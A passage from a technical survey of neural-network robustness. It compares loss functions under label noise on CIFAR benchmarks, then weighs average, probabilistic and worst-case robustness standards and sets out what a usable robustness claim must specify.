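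Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared losses at higher swap rates, with three training runs each. They tuned each loss at η = 0.8 and used those settings throughout. ANL-CE is an earlier robust loss that combines two terms.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, η = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.8 | CIFAR-100, no swaps | CIFAR-100, η = 0.4 | CIFAR-100, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.7% | 32.6% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% |
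| Absolute error | 84.3% | 47.9% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 74.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% |
| ANL-CE | 87.3% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 61.8% | 28.1% |
| Unhinged | 86.2% | 50.5% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% |
| α-MAE | 88.2% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |

With 40% of labels wrong (η = 0.4), α-MAE was about 18 points more accurate than cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its lead over ANL-CE was about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. α-MAE lost little accuracy when the labels were correct.

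The gap between loss functions was much smaller in Leeney and colleagues' experiments. With a nominal 60% of labels swapped, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.2% with cross-entropy and 84.3% with generalised cross-entropy. They trained a small network on 512 features per image from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so the swapped labels could not damage the features. The small network also probably had less capacity to memorise the labels. Starting from good features may protect against swaps more than changing the loss does, though no single experiment here compares the two.

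### Swaps that favour certain classes

Leeney and colleagues' own loss, NBAM, models the swaps explicitly. Besides the usual class probabilities *p*, the network estimates the chance π(*x*) that an image's label is wrong and the probabilities *q* of the labels that it would then receive. The loss is

$$-\ln\big[(1-\pi(x))\,p(y\mid x)+\pi(x)\,q(y\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose an image of a cat has the label "dog", the network gives "dog" a probability of 1%, and it has learned π = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5 for this label. The bracket is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, and the loss is 2.2, compared with 4.6 for ordinary cross-entropy. The second term makes up 93% of the bracket, and this share is the estimated probability that the label is wrong.

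The table compares the losses at the same nominal rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Loss | Uniform, 40% | Class-dependent, 40% | Uniform, 60% | Class-dependent, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.8% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 85.3% | 80.2% | 84.3% | 58.7% |
| NBAM | 85.2% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 64.2% |

At the 40% setting, class-dependent swaps do more harm than uniform swaps, even though they make 16% of all labels wrong and uniform swaps make 36% wrong. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of severity when comparing swap rules.

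NBAM correctly identified which wrong label each of the four affected classes received, but did not flag trucks as a class with many errors. Its 1.2-point lead over generalised cross-entropy at 40% is uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of 0.5 and 0.7 points.

At a swap rate of 60%, most images in the four affected classes have the wrong label. Most trucks, for example, are labelled "automobile". A network that learned each class's most frequent label perfectly would get only the six unaffected classes right, for an accuracy of 60%. Of the five losses compared, generalised cross-entropy did best under uniform swaps at this rate and worst under class-dependent swaps. It gives little weight to labels that disagree with the majority, which in these four classes are the correct ones.

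Class-dependent swaps also removed the advantage of robust losses in one of Lemire Paquin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, but changing the learning-rate schedule restored it. Their main experiments used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. In a second set, they kept the rate constant for 95% of training and then divided it by ten.

| Loss, CIFAR-100 | Uniform, η = 0.8, cosine | Uniform, η = 0.8, one late step | Class-dependent, η = 0.4, cosine | Class-dependent, η = 0.4, one late step |
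|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 14.7% | 21.7% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| ANL-CE | 28.1% | 32.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| Unhinged | 21.0% | 37.1% | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| α-MAE | 29.9% | 37.2% | 42.0% | 65.0% |

A ranking of losses under one learning-rate schedule may not hold under another. Under class-dependent swaps, cross-entropy did as well as any robust loss with the cosine schedule, but the unhinged loss beat it by almost 16 points when the learning rate dropped in a single late step. The change of schedule alone raised the unhinged loss's score by 22 points. This fits Horváth and colleagues' observation that memorisation accompanies the fall in learning rate, because a late drop leaves little time for it.

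### Targeted swaps and small groups

Methods that work well under uniform label swaps can fail when the swaps are targeted. Horváth and colleagues tested a sampling method that trains most often on examples with large gradients, which normally makes learning more efficient. With 25% of labels swapped uniformly, it reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. When the same number of swaps were applied to the examples with the largest gradients, 83% of its training steps used mislabelled images, and its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

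Their alternative first trains three small networks briefly and ranks all examples by loss in each. A mislabelled image tends to be among the hardest for all three, while the rank of a correctly labelled but borderline image varies between the networks. For example, ranks of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 have a variance of less than 0.0001, whereas ranks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.027. The method trains more often on high-variance examples. It reached 87.0% under uniform swaps and 84.5% under targeted ones, and the final network had learned only 9% and 15% of the wrong labels, respectively.

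The same rankings can also help choose a subset of the data for training. Horváth and colleagues kept a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images after 25% targeted label swaps. Training on a random quarter gave 74.7% accuracy. Keeping the examples with the largest prediction errors, a common way to find informative data, gave 9.4%, because 87% of those examples had wrong labels. Keeping images with average ranks near the middle gave 85.9%, with under 4% wrong labels. Another rule selected a subset with 0.1% wrong labels but reached 79.7%, because it kept mostly easy images and removed difficult ones that were correctly labelled.

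Swaps can also be concentrated in a small group that cannot be identified from the class labels. Suppose a hospital network has 1,000 scans, each labelled healthy or diseased, and 50 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 5% of each clinic's labels are wrong, and the true class keeps a large majority. If all 50 come from a clinic that supplied 80 scans, 62.5% of that clinic's labels are wrong. A neural network that can recognise the clinic's scanner from the image may learn the wrong answer for nearly all of that clinic's patients. Overall accuracy would fall by at most about eight points and could still look acceptable.

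### Human label errors

CIFAR-10N replaces the labels of CIFAR-10 with human annotations, about 40% of which are wrong in its noisiest version. Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the same settings for this version as for artificial swaps, so the two kinds of label noise can be compared directly.

| Loss | 40% uniform swaps | About 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|
| ANL-CE | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| Unhinged | 86.2% | 77.2% |
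| α-MAE | 88.2% | 81.3% |

Human labeling errors lowered each method's accuracy by seven to nine points more than uniform swaps did, probably because people confuse similar classes and mislabel ambiguous pictures, so their mistakes form patterns that a network can learn. The ranking of these three losses stayed the same. On the version of CIFAR-100 with human errors, α-MAE reached 59.4% and ANL-CE reached 56.4%.

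The ranking of methods for choosing a subset of the data did change. Horváth and colleagues again kept a quarter of the images, this time with the human labels. The rule based on middling average rank, their best under targeted swaps, reached 66.8%. The rule based on the variance of the ranks reached 71.4%, and the one that had kept mostly easy images reached 76.9%. Success against artificial swaps is therefore limited evidence that a method will handle real annotation errors, even when the share of wrong labels is the same.

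### Wrong labels in the test set

Swaps in the test labels lower the measured accuracy without making the network any worse. Suppose a ten-class network has a true accuracy of 95% and uniform swaps make 10% of the test labels wrong. By the same formula as for noisy validation labels, its expected score is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times\frac{0.05}{9}=85.6\%$$

A perfect network would score 90%. Differences between networks also shrink, since each point of true accuracy adds only 0.89 points to the score. If the swaps are uniform and their rate is known, a researcher can estimate true accuracy by subtracting 1.1 points from the score and dividing by 0.889.

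This correction fails when the training and test labels share a systematic error, the case that Brodley and Friedl warned about. If annotators call every husky a wolf and huskies make up 10% of the test images, a network that copies this mistake but is otherwise perfect scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A network that gets every image right scores 90%. The test ranks the worse network first, and more labels from the same annotators would not help. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* reports that networks can tolerate 100 random training labels for each correct one, but it still calls for test labels that experts have checked.

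## What counts as robust performance?

The same network can count as robust by one standard and not by another. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 94% of noisy images correctly. On 89% of the test images, it was right for at least 99% of the noise draws. But under an attack limited to the same maximum change per pixel value, it was right on fewer than 1% of the images.

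### Where each standard fits

High average accuracy under noise is a good standard when every mistake does about the same harm and only the total number matters. For example, a machine that sorts a million parcels a day with 99% accuracy missorts 10,000 of them, and it matters little which ones.

A narrower criterion for robustness is how little accuracy a network loses under noise. A hospital that has already accepted a network's clean accuracy may only want to know how many extra errors a noisier scanner will cause. Siedel and colleagues' score for barely visible noise measures degradation, but like other such measures, it favours networks with low clean accuracy.

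Requiring a network to be correct on each input with at least a set probability suits uses where every case needs reliable treatment but some risk is acceptable. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. They argue that this network will almost certainly make some errors, so the manufacturer needs to know whether the probability of an error is low enough.

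Requiring a correct output for every perturbation within a radius is the right standard when an opponent controls the input, since the opponent will search for a perturbation that causes an error, however rare. Matching human performance makes most sense as a standard when a network takes over a task that people already do well enough.

### Two networks with 99% accuracy

Suppose two networks are both 99% accurate under the same noise. One fails on 1% of noise draws for each image, while the other fails on every draw for 1% of the images and never fails on the rest.

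| Standard | Scattered errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under noise | 99% | 99% |
| Images classified correctly in at least 98% of draws | 100% | 99% |
| Images classified correctly in at least 99.5% of draws | 0% | 99% |
| Average accuracy, majority vote over three independent draws | 99.97% | 99% |

If each image must be classified correctly in at least 99.5% of draws, the scattered-error network meets the requirement for no images and the fixed-error network meets it for 99% of them. If the requirement is lowered to 98%, the scattered-error network meets it for more images than the fixed-error network does.

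Which network is better depends on how people will use it. Taking three pictures and accepting the majority answer almost eliminates scattered errors but does not reduce fixed ones. However, fixed errors are easier to find in testing, and an operator who knows which images cause them can send those images to a person.

Average accuracy *A* does limit how many images can be unreliable. If an image fails on more than a share *ρ* of draws, it adds more than *ρ* to the total failure rate, so the share of images that meet the requirement is at least

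$$1-\frac{1-A}{\rho}$$

With 99% average accuracy, the formula guarantees that at least 90% of images pass at *ρ* = 10%, but it gives no guarantee at *ρ* = 0.5%. Guaranteeing that 99% of images pass at *ρ* = 0.5% would require an average accuracy of 99.995%.

Real networks fall between the two extremes. Ford and colleagues measured the failure rate of each CIFAR-10 test image for a network trained and tested on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 40% of the images had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 noise draws, so the errors were not confined to a few difficult images.

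### Probabilistic robustness

Webb and colleagues measure the probability that a network fails around a given input:

$$\mathcal{I}[p,s]=\mathbb{P}_{X\sim p}\big(s(X)\ge 0\big)=\int \mathbf{1}\{s(x)\ge 0\}\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here *p* is the distribution of perturbed inputs, such as uniform noise around one photograph. The function *s* measures how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, it is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the desired class, so it reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

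The integral measures accuracy if the desired class is the true label, and consistency if it is the network's own answer on the clean image. Webb and colleagues use the network's own answer in their example with handwritten digits.

Robey and colleagues use the true label and add a tolerance *ρ* for each image. Over a whole data distribution, their score is

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(h(x+\delta)=y\big)\ge 1-\rho\Big]$$

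where *h* is the classifier and *δ* is the random noise. The inner probability covers the noise on one image, and the outer one gives the share of images that pass. Even *ρ* = 0 is slightly weaker than the worst-case standard, because it ignores failures that have zero probability, such as a single isolated point.

A robustness requirement can be far easier to meet if it allows a tiny failure rate. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and the noise is drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius 1. An image must lie at least 0.042 from the decision boundary to keep its label under 99% of draws, 0.086 to keep it under all but one in a million, and 1 to keep it under every perturbation in the ball. The distance roughly doubles between the first requirement and the second, then grows by a factor of nearly 12 between the second and the third.

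Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers that separate two Gaussian classes. For any fixed *ρ* above 0 and up to 1/2, the extra error over the best possible clean performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* as the input dimension *d* grows, but it does not shrink when *ρ* = 0. This supports their view that worst-case training can sacrifice a lot of accuracy to prevent very rare failures. Real networks with curved boundaries may behave differently.

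### Measuring rare failures

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, since *n* draws without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 3/*n*. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs and calculate *s* for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest values of *s*, which are closest to failing.
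3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy around at random without letting *s* fall below the level just reached.
4. Repeat until *s* reaches zero, and multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If it takes eight stages that each keep a tenth, the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁸.

One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had defined 500 properties for this network, and formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Plain random sampling found no violation for eight of the 172, even with ten billion draws per property. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

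The estimate is reliable only if the random moves explore the inputs well. The method stops and returns zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a result of zero does not prove that there are no failures. Webb and colleagues warn that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

### Results depend on the standard

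Robey and colleagues train a network to minimise its average loss over the worst fraction *ρ* of noise draws. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. They compared their method with others on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise of half-width 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Images right in at least 99% of draws | Accuracy under attack |
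|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Ordinary training beats adversarial training by seven points on average accuracy under noise but trails it by three points on the per-image score. The CVaR method has the best results on both measures and the worst under attack. On handwritten digits, its per-image score differs from that of adversarial training by 0.2 points, but its accuracy under attack is 26%, compared with 94% for adversarial training.

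Measuring per-image scores precisely takes many draws. Robey and colleagues measured average accuracy with 100 draws per image. If they used the same number for the per-image score, an image with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 40% chance of passing the 99% requirement.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 trained networks and seven datasets. They found that adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. They suggest that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

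That conclusion depends partly on which images are counted. PRBench measures probabilistic robustness only on images the network classifies correctly without noise, so a network with lower clean accuracy may be tested on fewer of the difficult images. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives a rough score over all test images. The table does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT-PR is a form of adversarial training designed to improve probabilistic robustness.

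| Training | Clean accuracy | PRBench score, right in at least 99% of draws, half-width 0.03 | Same score over all images | Average accuracy over all images, half-width 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85% | 58% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89% | 78% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83% | 71% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82% | 81% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 85% | 84% |

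Over all images, training with uniform noise does best under the weaker noise, and adversarial training does worse than ordinary training. Under the stronger noise, the adversarially trained networks still lead. A network trained on uniform noise of that strength might close the gap, but the comparison doesn't include one. Noise training is also much faster, taking 3 seconds per epoch compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for AT-PR.

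Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not meaningfully robust. This is a good objection to consistency scores, but it doesn't apply to Robey and colleagues' formula, which compares each answer with the true label and so already counts such images as failures.

The two papers also report conflicting results for the CVaR method. It beat noise augmentation by nine points in Robey and colleagues' per-image test but trailed uniform-noise training by six points in the converted PRBench scores. Differences in network or tuning might explain this, but the evidence that the CVaR method improves on simple noise augmentation is weak.

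*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), theoretically links training loss to probabilistic robustness. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. By Markov's inequality, the probability of misclassifying an image under noise is at most the image's average loss under that noise divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.01 limits this probability to 1.4%.

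Their theorem expresses this bound using the divergence between two probability distributions, but the terms reduce to the average loss under noise, so maximising the bound has the same goal as noise augmentation. Their algorithm differs from noise augmentation because it samples adversarial perturbations and gives the most extreme ones less weight. They report that it consistently improved probabilistic robustness.

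### What errors under noise imply about attacks

Ford and colleagues argue that a network's errors under Gaussian noise largely explain its vulnerability to attack. Noisy versions of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image. If the decision boundary is flat, it cuts a cap off this sphere, and the error rate is the cap's share of the surface. In high dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% of it must pass close to the clean image, and a small change to the image can cause an error.

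The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to boundaries of any shape, but only for the noisy images. Under noise of standard deviation *σ* with an error rate *μ* below one half, at least half of them lie within

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds because, among all sets of errors with the same probability, a half-space gains the least probability when its edge moves outwards by a fixed distance. At *σ* = 0.1, keeping most noisy images more than 0.5 away from an error requires an error rate below about 3 in 10 million.

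Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks and found them already close to the theoretical limit. The networks would therefore have to make far fewer errors under noise before noisy images became much harder to attack.

A low error rate under noise does not show that a network can withstand attacks. In a linear classifier that weights 3,072 input values equally, uniform noise of half-width *r* typically moves the score by about 0.58*r*, but an attacker who can change every value by up to *r* can move it by 55*r*. If an image has a score of 2.9*r*, noise changes its label in only about 3 in 10 million draws, while an attacker can change it with 5% of the permitted change. This could explain why Robey and colleagues' network did so well under noise and failed almost completely under attack.

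A network that withstands every perturbation in a set also withstands any random noise confined to that set, but not necessarily noise that goes outside it. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit classifier that resists small changes, apparently by learning to threshold the pixel values. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it was 78% accurate, compared with 97% for an ordinarily trained network.

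Noise tests can still expose false claims of worst-case robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they made it hard for standard attacks to find errors. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Failing a noise test makes a claim of worst-case robustness suspect but doesn't refute it, since the digit classifier would also fail despite its resistance to small changes.

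### Adversarial training against Gaussian augmentation

Ford and colleagues also compared the two training methods on CIFAR-10-C. For Gaussian augmentation, they drew a new noise strength for each image, up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise and blur rows average their results for three kinds of noise and five kinds of blur.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
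|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Noise | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Blur | 74.6% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training have almost equal overall averages, but Gaussian augmentation is ten points better on noise and adversarial training is five points better on blur. Ordinary training is best on fog and contrast by a wide margin. At the most severe contrast setting, its accuracy was 86%, compared with 55% for adversarial training and 19% for Gaussian augmentation.

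Stronger training noise made matters worse. With standard deviations up to 0.4, the overall average fell to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training.

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of Gaussian noise that the network tolerated. Adversarial training had the greater effect on distance, and Gaussian augmentation on noise tolerance. The two kinds of robustness are therefore connected, but training for one is an inefficient way to improve the other.

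### Parity with people

Comparing networks with people avoids setting an arbitrary noise limit, because human performance shows how much noise a viewer can reasonably be expected to handle. Ford and colleagues cite 2017 work by Dodge and Karam in which networks were clearly worse than people at classifying images with Gaussian noise.

Matching human accuracy on average is a weak form of parity. If a person and a network each classify 90% of noisy images correctly and their errors are independent, the network fails on 10% of the images that the person gets right. Ford and colleagues note that one of their networks was in some sense superhuman on clean images but still made mistakes that no person would make. A stricter test measures the network's accuracy on only the noisy images that people classify reliably.

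A comparison with human performance still depends on who the people are and how long they look. Shen and colleagues' experiment gave people 200-millisecond glimpses, which are a reasonable basis for comparing quick recognition, but a radiologist who can study a scan for several minutes sets a much higher standard.

### Official definitions

General definitions of robustness leave many of these choices open. Tocchetti and colleagues report that the European High-Level Expert Group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* list robustness as a core principle. Their survey also gives a common definition of robustness as insensitivity to errors in a model's parameters. A network could meet that definition and still fail on noisy inputs.

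Technical standards address noisy inputs more directly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of an international series on the robustness of neural networks. According to the survey's account of the draft, robustness specifications typically describe conditions that can change, naturally or through an adversary, where the network is used. This description covers both random noise and attacks, but to test a network against it, a developer must also choose a noise strength and an acceptable failure rate.

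The survey describes the aim of verification as either correct outputs or a very low probability of incorrect ones, within a specified bound. These are different standards, as Robey and colleagues' results show. According to the survey, formal verification is suitable only for small networks, and testing and statistical methods are preferable for larger ones. For most networks in use, a claim of robustness will therefore be statistical and needs to specify what probability of incorrect outputs counts as "very low".

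### What a usable claim must state

A developer could make the following claim about a network that reads chest scans:

> The network gives the correct diagnosis in at least 99.5% of noise draws for at least 97% of scans, with 95% confidence. The noise is independent and uniform, with half-width 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1. It is added before resizing, and the results are clipped to between 0 and 1. The claim applies to adult patients at the three hospitals that supplied the test scans.

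The claim has to specify these six things:

1. **Corruption:** the distribution of the noise, whether errors in different pixels are independent, and where in the processing the noise enters.
2. **Severity:** the strength of the noise in stated units, before or after clipping.
3. **Score:** whether it measures accuracy or consistency, and whether it covers all inputs or only those that the network classifies correctly without noise. Clean accuracy should appear beside it.
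4. **Threshold:** the required probability for each input and the share of inputs that must meet it, both chosen before the test.
5. **Confidence:** the number of inputs and noise draws, and the uncertainty that remains.
6. **Intended conditions:** the devices, users and inputs that the test represents.

*Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu, 2024) proposes hypothesis testing to measure probabilistic robustness. In a simple test of this kind, a scan passes if the network makes no errors in 598 draws. A scan with a true failure rate of 0.5% or more then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

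Suppose the developer tests 10,000 scans, for a total of about six million runs, and 9,750 scans pass. Allowing for the random choice of scans lowers the pass rate from 97.5% to about 97.2%. Allowing for unreliable scans that pass by luck lowers it further to about 97.1%, which supports the claim of 97%. The test is cautious because it also rejects many scans whose failure rate is only slightly below 0.5%.

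Even a well-supported claim about a network may not hold for the system that uses it. Zhao (2025) discusses the difficulty of extending such claims to whole systems in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. For example, a vehicle camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% means 108 errors an hour. The vehicle can ignore most of these if they are scattered, by waiting until several frames agree, but if they all come in a row, it misreads the road for 3.6 seconds.
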